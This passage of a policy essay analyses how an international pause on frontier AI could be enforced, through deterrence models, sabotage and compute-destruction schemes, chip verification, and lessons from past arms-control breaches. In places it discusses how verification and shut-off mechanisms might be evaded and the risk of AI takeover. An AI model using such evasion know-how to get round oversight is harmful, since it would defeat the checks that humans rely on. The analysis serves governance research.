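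Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the minimum workable window to 3.45 months and lets the agreement last until month 31.8, after which the follower could no longer catch up after a breakout. Doubling the cost lengthens the minimum workable window to 13.8 months, which is longer than the follower's window ever is, so the agreement cannot begin.

### What deterrence leaves undone

At the minimum level of monitoring, a breach still has a 68% chance of succeeding. A government is deterred only because failure would leave it 1.5 worse off than keeping the pause, while success would leave it only 0.7 better off. This should restrain a government that shares Gan's estimates, but it offers poor protection against one that overrates its chances or values control more highly.

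Governments would have to spend far more than they are willing to if they wanted to catch most breaches. To hold the share of breaches that succeed to 10% at the start of the pause, they would need ln(10)/12, or 0.19, findings a month, over three times the rate they are willing to pay for. Even if monitoring used up everything they gain from cooperating, they would catch only about half of breaches in time.

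Gan may assume too high a price for monitoring, though. In the game's units, deterring a cheater at the start costs each country 0.86, more than the 0.8 cost of a full AI development programme. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's verification hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If monitoring cost a tenth of what Gan assumes, governments could afford enough to catch about 96% of breaches even at month 24.

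However, inspectors cannot learn anything about a site they cannot find, no matter how much money they spend. Gan also counts only the resources that monitoring uses, and leaves out the harm a country might suffer by letting a rival look inside its data centres. These two problems may be greater obstacles than the price of cameras and network taps.

The game also makes cooperation easier because every finding is true and public, so nobody restarts over a false alarm. But it covers only one round of decisions, and governments that expected to deal with each other for years would have more reason to cooperate. Even when the agreement can hold, both countries may still race, since each will race if it expects the other to.

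### How other assumptions move the dates

| Change to the example | Shortest catch-up time that works (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.9 | It cannot begin |
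| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 | 25.5 |

A one-month delay before restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. Such a delay would be a serious problem for a long, strict halt like MIRI's, because the researchers and training teams might have moved to other work.

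Evenly matched rivals are harder to hold to an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader can catch up so quickly that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The two countries could begin an agreement only if monitoring cost less, and halving the cost would be enough. When the rivals are also equal in capability, the agreement lasts until month 5.7 if a lead must reach nine months to be decisive, but it never begins if six months is enough.

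The leader can also cheat. In Gan's main example, the follower's government has 12 months to respond throughout the pause, but the leader's compute is also growing. If a 12-month lead is decisive for the leader, the government's window shrinks too, and the last workable date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

The most promising change is to require both countries to do the same safety research and to verify that they do it. Gan estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying the same cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less attractive, and governments are willing to spend more on monitoring. They would still be better off if checking the safety research made monitoring up to 27% more expensive.

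### When the threat to restart is not credible

A race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe in the game, but 80% in Gan's model of AI development. If governments believe the higher figure, a leader that discovers a breach at the start of the pause would rather keep waiting than join a race that will probably end in catastrophe. A follower that knows this has no reason to fear discovery, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

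Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Governments would need some other threat to deter cheating in the first six months.

If the leader's own risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the agreement holds only until month 0.1 because avoiding a race is worth so little. Halving the monitoring cost extends the agreement to month 5.3. The threat to restart can work on its own only if leaders fear a race enough to accept the costs of an agreement, but not so much that they would refuse to race.

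Restarting frontier AI development would probably be a fast enough response to a covert project. Kokotajlo points out in 80,000 Hours that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the main AI projects could probably do it in a few months. A government that found the hidden cluster in time could overtake it. But restarting would begin the kind of race that the pause was meant to prevent, and the government would have good reason to try to shut the cluster down first.

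### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. The idea is that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage (Hendrycks and Khoja, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, 2025). It would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger its survival, and the rival would hold back for fear of losing the project.

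Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and escalate to physical attacks on data centres or power plants. To keep the standoff stable, the proposal would have governments explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside the data centres.

A cyberattack could be very fast if the attackers already had access to the target, and a government might order one because it could deny responsibility. But the developers could repair their systems and start again. Secret access also makes a poor threat, since a rival that knew about it would try to remove it. Physical attacks do more lasting damage and are easier to threaten openly, but they carry a much greater risk of war.

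Critics doubt that governments would know when to act. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the plan is harder to carry out than its authors acknowledge, because deterrence depends on seeing what a rival is doing. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. He, Delaney and Abecassis have questioned whether powerful states would have the foresight to consider aggressive measures against a rival that was racing ahead.

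In an AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about foresight. They say intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects. They also argue that if a country let AI systems design their own successors with minimal human oversight, even its allies would be gravely concerned, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

That is a reasonable case that governments would pay attention, but they would still have to recognise when to act. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this problem with detecting a nuclear attack. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other can see them. The equivalent alarm for AI might be a panel of experts, who often disagree, concluding that a dangerous project has started or might have started. A government could start a war over a harmless project if it acted too early,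 or respond too late if it waited for certainty.

A pause would give governments a clearer line to enforce. Without an agreement, they have to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence. If an agreement forbids all training runs above a certain size, they only have to establish that such a run took place. But governments that expect sabotage will be reluctant to tell inspectors where their data centres are, because rivals could use that information to choose targets.

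### Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A tries to solve this by deliberately making data centres easy to destroy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes its method, mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), as a version of MAIM. The aim is to undo the build-up of compute if the agreement collapses, so that a renewed race would start from roughly pre-deal conditions. Only the data centres built after the deal would be at risk. Each country would keep about as much compute as it had before the deal, held in what the plan calls cold storage.

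The plan has two mechanisms, which are meant to be used together. In the first, a country's new chips work only while they keep receiving a code from the rival. If China stops sending codes, the American chips stop, and the United States can do the same to Chinese chips. The second is a backup in case somebody bypasses the first. The United States would build its new data centres within easy reach of China, in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build its own within easy reach of the United States, in a country such as Canada.

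If the deal broke down, each country could seize the other's data centres, and Kokotajlo expects the staff to destroy the chips before they could be captured. He told 80,000 Hours that this would be less likely to cause a world war than firing missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington.

The host countries would have to agree. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations, although host governments and chip suppliers have their own interests and would bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees. Kokotajlo accepts that they would want something in return. He thinks several countries would welcome the influence, and that Mongolia, for instance, might ask for part ownership of the data centres. The bargaining could take a long time,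 and until it was finished the new data centres would have to be built at home or left unbuilt.

### Whether destruction would come in time

Forethought has three objections to MACD. The first is that detection might take too long. After several years of growth in compute, an intelligence explosion could be over within days, or far enough along for the cheater to copy out the model weights and new algorithms before losing its data centres. The cheater would then have a head start in the race to rebuild. Verification equipment would also have to withstand millions of expert-level AI systems searching it for weaknesses. Forethought suggests training AI systems worldwide to refuse such work, but admits this is tricky, because people who want to strengthen the equipment also need to study its flaws.

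Kokotajlo's answer is that research would be open under Plan A. Data centres used for research would publish logs of their activity in real time, so rival companies and foreign governments could see a dangerous experiment almost as soon as it began. Monthly inspections would leave developers several weeks to cheat between visits, and a small team of officials might not understand what they were seeing. The logs would work well against a company that breaks the rules openly, but less well against a government that has learned to falsify them, which is the case that worries Forethought.

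The second objection is that a cheater might prevent the destruction. It could disable the shut-off mechanism in its chips beforehand, disrupt the rival's armed forces, and fly in troops to defend its data centres. Forethought proposes keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres, which would partly address this problem.

A third AI power would complicate matters further. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither country alone could then destroy all of Europe's compute, so Europe and China could together start an intelligence explosion that the United States could not stop.

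The codes are a better defence against a surprise move than the threat to seize buildings, because a chip stops working unless the rival keeps sending codes. If the chips could be restarted later, a worried government might also be able to respond more mildly, by withholding its codes for a few days while it investigated. Its rival would probably do the same, and both economies would be harmed, but neither government would have to decide within hours whether to destroy anything. This depends on shut-off mechanisms that a state cannot defeat, even with years of physical access to its own chips.

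### Whether a government would go through with it

Forethought worries most about its third objection, that governments might not dare to act. Fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking in a nuclear standoff, but under MACD it would stop a country from punishing a cheater, because a country that destroyed the cheater's data centres would lose its own.

The response would have to destroy chip factories as well as data centres, since the cheater could otherwise replace its data centres quickly. It would also have to destroy robots, because billions of them could soon rebuild the factories. By then, these targets would make up most of the physical economy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against carrying out MACD.

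Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be enormous, but considers this an advantage. In 80,000 Hours he says governments should not be able to destroy each other's compute over a tariff. They should do it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival's unilateral leap to superintelligence, and settle lesser disputes by diplomacy.

Gan's game does not include destruction, but adding it shows why it is so difficult to get right how damaging destruction should be. Suppose destruction returns both countries to their position under the pause, worth 2.5, minus a loss L. The country that discovers the breach will choose destruction over a race, worth 1.0, only if L is below 1.5. But then the cheater also ends up better off than in a race, so it has less to fear. To deter it, inspectors must catch at least 0.7/(0.7 + L) of breaches in time.

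| Loss to each country (L) | What each is left with | Response to a breach | Share of breaches inspectors must catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.3 | Destruction | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | Destruction | 58% |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | Destruction | 41% |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | A race, because destruction costs too much | 32% |

The more damage a form of destruction would do, the more frightening the threat of it is, but the harder it is to believe. The loss from destruction would also grow each year as more of the economy came to depend on AI. Meanwhile, successful safety research would make a race look less dangerous. If leaders thought a race carried a 20% risk instead of 40%, it would be worth 1.6 to them, and they would choose destruction only if L were below 0.9. The threat could therefore lose credibility because the agreement was working well.

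Kokotajlo describes a similar possibility, in which a new president who favours AI takes office after several years of real progress on alignment, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments doubt it but think things will probably be fine, and they may be "too chicken" to wreck the world economy over a danger that might not exist. The United States goes ahead, betting that they won't carry out their threats. Kokotajlo considers even this outcome much better than the present situation, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

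That is a good defence of Plan A as a whole, but it leaves much of Forethought's objection unanswered, because the compute built in those years could still speed up an intelligence explosion.

China would also lose more than the United States. Forethought notes that reducing both countries to their cold storage would restore the ten-to-one advantage in compute that the United States had before the deal. If China responded to an American breakout this way, it would destroy its own best chance of winning a race, so its threat looks weaker than the American threat against a Chinese breakout.

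Forethought suggests that, as the stock of compute grows, governments let highly reliable AI systems attack data centres when they detect a breach, without waiting for human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but governments would have to trust AI with an enormously destructive decision during a pause that exists because nobody knows how far to trust AI. The risk of a mistake would also accumulate. If two sides each had a system with a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 18%.

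### Using the threat for other purposes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that governments would refuse such an arrangement. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might trigger the destruction to gain an economic advantage. An unstable leader might trigger it for no good reason. Governments would also find the definite danger of letting a rival cripple their economy easier to understand than the diffuse, uncertain risk of an AI takeover.

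Under Plan A, countries would also have to use threats to settle ordinary disputes, because the plan has no set procedure for resolving them. In the scenario's dispute over continual learning, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, shout and make threats until they agree to ban it. The author asks whether the plan is to have regular crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

An AI Futures Project author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better one. The author added that transparency and MACD would improve on the status quo even if governments handled each dispute as it arose. That may be true, but vague rules weaken deterrence. A company could develop a forbidden capability in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify destroying the world's data centres. A list agreed in advance, with a specific penalty for each kind of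 breach, would give governments a way to respond to the early steps.

Deterrence cannot prevent a mistake that both governments make. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about Plan A is that regulators will mistakenly approve something very dangerous, in which case there would be no cheater to punish.

### Whether frightened leaders would enforce a ban

MIRI's technical governance team thinks that most of these problems would disappear if leaders understood the danger. A government that believed superintelligence would probably kill everyone would tell other countries to accept monitoring or lose their AI infrastructure, and would mean it even if that risked military retaliation. It would also spend billions of dollars to improve inspections if they proved inadequate. The team compares this to the Second World War, when Americans transformed their society to fight a war that was mostly overseas.

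How frightened a leader would have to be depends on the alternatives. Suppose the leader thinks a forbidden project will kill everyone with probability q, and a strike will stop it with probability s. The strike starts a major war with probability v, and the leader considers that war a fraction f as bad as extinction. Leaving economic losses aside, the strike is worthwhile when

s·q > v·f

If a strike has a 50% chance of working and a 20% chance of starting a war half as bad as extinction, it is worth ordering only if q, the chance of extinction from AI, is above 20%. If the strike has a 90% chance of working, q must be above 11%. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, which they call unacceptable. On these illustrative numbers, a leader who agreed with those experts would not order either strike, but a leader as worried as MIRI's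 researchers would order both.

Plan A's arrangements would considerably lower the threshold for q. If data centres in a third country reduced the chance of war to 5%, and the attack had a 90% chance of working, q would only have to exceed 3%. MIRI's approach would keep the economic losses smaller, because its agreement would not let AI grow into most of the economy. A combination of the two, with few new data centres and all of them within a rival's reach, might be easier to enforce than either.

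Fear would also reduce the temptation to cheat. Leaders who are frightened enough of a secret project would prefer to keep the pause even without a deterrent, as long as they trust their rival to keep it too. MIRI's argument is strongest on this point, since widespread fear would help an agreement even if nobody was prepared to bomb a data centre.

The threat of restarting the race would deter cheating only if both governments feared superintelligence at the same time and continued to fear it. A leader who thinks superintelligence is controllable would still be tempted to cheat, and might bet that a more frightened rival would rather wait than restart the race. That leaves the threat of destruction as the main deterrent, against a nuclear-armed opponent. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not exist today.

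A disaster or a near miss could quickly convince leaders of the danger, but a successful pause might weaken that conviction. After ten years without a catastrophe, voters would still see the ban's drawbacks every day and might conclude that the danger had been exaggerated. A treaty could provide for automatic penalties so that enforcement would depend less on how frightened leaders were at the time, but they could still decline to impose them.

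## What earlier arms agreements show about cheating, joining and leaving

Governments have hidden forbidden programmes before, and the time it took to discover them gives a rough idea of how long a breach of an AI pause might go undetected. In Gan's model, a leader that has stopped has about 12 months to respond if a follower breaks out at the start of a pause, but less than six months if the breakout comes two years later.

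### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* notes that it was weak because it allowed no inspections. The Soviet Union signed immediately, but in 1973 and 1974 its leaders founded Biopreparat, which hid weapons work behind civilian biotechnology (Davis, 1999, *Nuclear blindness*). At its height, Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees, and civilian research never made up much more than 15% of its activity.

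Western governments had a strong clue in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. A senior British official still described the threat from biological weapons as "nebulous". The programme stayed secret until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat in January 1991, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Senior Russian officials have since denied that it broke the convention. The military's own biological institutes were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas (2016) reviewed the case in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*.

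The programme had tens of thousands of staff and stayed hidden for about 16 years, until a defector exposed it. That is a reason to doubt that whistleblowers would expose a covert AI project quickly. But the West was hardly looking for the programme. Davis says Western governments had cut budgets and closed the intelligence desks that covered biological weapons. There were also no inspectors, and no equivalent of the sales records for AI chips.

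Suspicion also encouraged the breach in this case. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet leaders did not believe it would do something so foolish. American intelligence may have strengthened their suspicion. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme.

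### Nuclear programmes in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq came very close to building a nuclear weapon while hiding the extent of its progress from the United States, according to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019). Even after United Nations inspectors entered the country, Iraq kept hiding parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

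American intelligence then made the opposite mistake. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but analysts concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that it was still pursuing banned weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, which they attributed to Iraq's skill at concealment. The United States invaded in 2003. A government that had once hidden a large AI cluster might find it just as hard to prove that it no longer had one.

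In 1992, within months of their first visits to North Korea, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), changed its mind before the notice expired, and withdrew in 2003 (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments had 14 years to respond to the inspectors' discovery, but neither negotiations nor sanctions stopped the programme.

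The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to act on breaches because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet case partly supports this. The first visit to Biopreparat took place in secret, and the United States and Britain were still pressing Russia about the programme in 1993, four years after Pasechnik's defection. Iraq is a counterexample, but it had no nuclear weapons with which to deter an invasion. A breach by China or the United States would probably look more like the Soviet case, with quiet diplomacy lasting longer than a short response window would allow.

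The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to give other countries time to respond if Iran broke the limits on its nuclear program. The Obama administration said the deal would lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran then exceeded the limits in stages, and by 2023 a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

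The response window in Gan's model of a pause also starts at a year, but it shrinks because compute keeps growing. Iran's window was meant to stay at a year for about a decade, because the deal capped both its centrifuges and its stock of uranium. Iran would also have needed more time to turn the uranium into a working weapon, while a country that breaks out of an AI pause might be able to use each improved model immediately. The deal's most useful precedent is probably its cap on equipment, which supports freezing compute if a breakout is what governments fear most.

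### The banned gas that came back

The Montreal Protocol banned worldwide production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys ozone, from 2010. Two scientific networks measure its concentration at 13 remote sites. By 2013 the concentration should have been falling faster than before, but it was falling more slowly. In 2018 scientists announced that someone was probably making the gas again. Emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year to about 70,000, according to NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs one of the networks.

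The global measurements could not show where the emissions came from. A 2019 study used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of them to eastern China, but nobody could locate the rest because too few stations covered other regions, according to the UN Environment Programme. Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* reported that the Chinese government cracked down on production, and global emissions had returned to roughly their earlier level by 2019.

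This is the most successful of these cases. Scientists found the breach without the producers' help, and it largely ended within about a year after the scientists announced it. But the Chinese government had little to gain from protecting illegal producers of a foam ingredient and would have far more to gain from a secret lead in AI. The gas also spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists can detect it thousands of kilometres away, while a training run leaves no such trace. And a five-year delay did little harm, because the extra gas should raise ozone-depleting chlorine in the atmosphere by less than 2.5%.

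Carbon tetrachloride, which manufacturers use to make CFC-11, is a closer parallel to the problem of telling permitted AI work from forbidden work. The Montreal Protocol bans its use as a solvent but allows it as an ingredient in other chemicals. More than a decade after the solvent ban took effect, factories in eastern China were still releasing about 7,600 tonnes a year, according to *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022*. The paper names the industries that might be responsible, but the permitted use makes a violation harder to prove.

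### Comparing the delays with the time available

In Gan's deterrence model, evidence of cheating arrives at random. Under the same assumption, treating each historical delay as the average time to discovery gives a rough chance of finding a similar breach within any period. The table gives this chance for 12 months, Gan's window at the start of a pause, and for 14 years, the time a covert project with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents might need to make a year of progress at the earlier pace.

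| Breach | Who found it | Delay | Chance of discovery within 12 months | Chance of discovery within 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A defector | About 16 years | 6% | 58% |
| Iraq's remaining programmes after 1991 | A defector | About 4 years | 22% | 97% |
| CFC-11 production | Atmospheric scientists | About 5 years | 18% | 94% |

In Gan's game, deterring a breach at the start of a pause requires about a 32% chance of discovery within the 12-month window, and none of these cases reaches it. However, that window applies to a whole national programme, most of which would be in declared data centres where monitors would already be present. North Korea's undeclared plutonium, which inspectors noticed within months, is a better guide to that kind of breach.

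The record is fairly encouraging about the chances of detecting a slow covert project. But if AI were only three months from automating its own research when the pause began, the same project would need three and a half years to reach that point. Its chance of staying hidden that long would be about 42% at Iraq's rate of discovery and 80% at the Soviet rate, which is another reason to start a pause early.

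Three cases are too few to support precise estimates. Historians also know most about breaches that were large and eventually came to light. Some breaches may never have been discovered, which would make the true record worse than it appears, while inspectors may have stopped others so early that they were forgotten.

### Why inspections can reveal too much

States often refuse to let inspectors see everything, even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain that access that would prove a country is keeping an agreement can also show its rival how to attack it. They find this problem in all the arms races they study, which account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

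Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, and τ the chance that monitoring reveals work that has not yet succeeded. Let S be what the two states gain together from having a deal, G what the cheater gains from success compared with being punished, and k the cost of the secret work. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a deal can prevent cheating if

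[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·S ≥ λ·G − k

The left-hand side is the reward for compliance that the cheater can expect to lose, either because monitors catch it or because its cheating succeeds and the deal ends. The right-hand side is its expected gain from cheating.

Suppose S is 4, G is 20 and k is 0.5. If secret work has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring needs to catch at least 31% of unfinished work. If that chance doubles to 20%, monitoring needs to catch at least 84%. If compute kept growing during an AI pause, forbidden work would get faster in much the same way, so governments would need to accept more intrusive monitoring every year.

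But there is also a limit to how much monitoring a state can safely accept. Above that limit, the other side learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to prevent cheating is below the limit. Coe and Vaynman find that without this limit, states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

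In Iraq, weapons inspections conflicted severely with Saddam Hussein's personal security. The security office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Letting inspectors into those places could have led to his death, and he obstructed them even when there were no weapons to find.

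Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit aircraft, because the same factories could make civilian planes and bombers, and only inspectors could tell which a factory was making. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly prepared it was for war.

The largest AI data centres resemble battleships in that satellites can find them without anyone's permission. Smaller clusters are more like aircraft factories, and under MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to visit a great many of them. The chips' ordinary work may also be secret, since a data centre can hold a company's model weights and run software for an army or an intelligence agency. Inspections would become more dangerous to accept as armed forces came to rely more on AI, but also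 more necessary as breakouts became faster.

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors can learn. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but later realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. The 1987 treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of permitted missiles.

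The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes possible equivalents for AI, such as meters that record chips' power use and communications without reading the data. Rivals could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre for the most sensitive checks. The board considers some combination promising, but experts disagree widely about verification built into chips. Optimists think tens of millions of dollars and two years would be enough to begin large-scale production, while some pessimists think it is impossible.

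Governments could also make monitoring simpler by adopting broader bans. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have outlawed all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, and relied on spies rather than inspectors to verify the ban. Nobody would have accepted the economic cost. Switching off most AI chips would likewise be easier to verify than a narrower ban, but economically costly.

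In November 2026, Shih, Song and colleagues, a team of Chinese and Western researchers, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* through the Safe AI Forum. They conclude that verification could let the US and China cooperate on a wider range of risks, and they describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. But they say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. They present the work partly as preparation for more capable AI, which may need more ambitious measures.

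*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that imperfect monitoring is enough if it makes cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the rational choice. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this, but a government would still have to estimate how tempted its rival is to cheat. In a later book, Vaynman argues that rivals who expect deception sometimes accept intensive verification during periods of political uncertainty, such as a change of leader. If so, an opportunity for an AI agreement could appear suddenly, and it would help to have the verification technology ready beforehand.

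### States that never join

A state that never signs an agreement can undermine it without cheating. MIRI wants participation at least as wide as that of the NPT, which has about 190 member states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. Nuclear deterrence has so far held despite these exceptions, but MIRI's researchers believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. If they are right, participation as wide as the NPT's would be enough only if the states outside the agreement were unable to build one.

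The MIRI Technical Governance Team's plan relies mostly on control of the chip supply to constrain countries outside the agreement, since they could not replace their chips as they wore out. Although North Korea could make its own plutonium, it could not make frontier chips. The plan is therefore much weaker if a country with a large stock of chips refuses to join, and the team considers it vital to bring such countries in.

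Countries outside the coalition could undermine it even with few chips. Companies from member states might move forbidden research there, and a handful of emigrating scientists could help a small programme considerably. Local firms with lower safety costs could undercut firms in the coalition, which would then lobby their own governments to leave. Over many years, better algorithms might cancel the coalition's advantage in compute.

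MIRI's proposal would first offer countries rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's supervised data centres for beneficial applications, and richer countries would provide technical help and pay more of the cost of monitoring. Members would cut off outsiders' chips, restrict their access to raw materials for the AI supply chain and ban imports of their AI services. They would also make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or carry out banned research anywhere in the world, so a scientist who moved abroad to continue would risk arrest. If a state seemed to be approaching superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling hardware.

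MIRI's team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with such states, but the results have been mixed. Most of the world imposed crippling sanctions on North Korea, and it built nuclear weapons anyway. Repeated sabotage delayed Iran's programme but did not settle the dispute. Pressure may work better on most countries with many AI chips, since they depend heavily on trade with the United States, China or both. But it would have to work before a programme got far, and a state that never signed could say it had broken no promise.

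### Leaving openly

A member can also announce that it is leaving. The United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, even though the treaty had no end date. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that other agreements from the same period have also collapsed, including the ban on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty on surveillance flights.

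Many treaties allow a member to leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Even without such a clause, the international law of treaties allows members to end an agreement by common consent and, in rare cases, allows one member to leave because of a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members in AI might count as such a change.

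Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI agreement that limits training compute. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members could give notice when construction began and be free to respond by the time it finished. A longer notice period could leave them bound while the outsider moved ahead. Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that two political scientists compared.

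Four months' notice would also give the other members time to prepare if one of them left to race. In Gan's examples, restarting takes a month or two, so they could be ready when the departing country was free to begin. But that depends on the country waiting out its notice, and Finke accepts that construction could become faster, particularly if a smaller data centre were enough to reach the limit. If no outsider could build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

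MIRI's draft instead has a 12-month withdrawal process, during which a departing state must help neutralise its data centres and other assets that could be used for superintelligence. The coalition could still act against the state afterwards. The process would protect the other members much better if the state complied, but a government leaving to race has little reason to disable its own chips first. Finke wants members to be able to respond to an outsider, while MIRI wants to prevent any state from gaining the freedom to build superintelligence by leaving.

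### What happens at a fixed end date

Finke surveyed earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for deciding when its purpose had been achieved and it could end. Several have a fixed term instead. New START had a ten-year term, which its members could extend once, by up to five years. They extended it in early 2021, days before it was due to expire, and it has since expired.

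An end date is easy to verify and familiar to diplomats, but it can arrive without AI having become safer. It also encourages developers to prepare for the restart. Finke notes that the parties might have to restrict these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. Companies that wanted the agreement to end would also know when to lobby.

The interwar naval treaties had a similar weakness. After about 14 years, any member of the Washington treaty could end it for everyone with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Japan used that right, and the naval race resumed. The limits had held back the construction of large warships for more than a decade, but the parties had no agreed way to continue once one of them wanted more ships.

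Finke would set limits for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the members could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. Finke's model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which governments first committed to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later. For AI, the limits would have to come first, because the technology moves too fast for governments to study it before acting.

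The weak point is that an extension needs the members' agreement, so a government that wanted to race could reject every condition and wait for the limits to lapse. Finke suggests that the approval of some members might be enough, although an outvoted superpower could leave. It would be safer for the limits to continue unless the members agreed to relax them, but one country could then block progress indefinitely, and governments might be less willing to sign.

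### How to tell that a pause has done its work

Finke judges possible conditions mainly by whether they track the real danger, then by how much freedom they leave governments, how easy they are to verify, and whether earlier treaties have used similar ones. The table gives Finke's informal ratings.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Tracks the danger | Leaves governments free | Easy to verify | Precedent |
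|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
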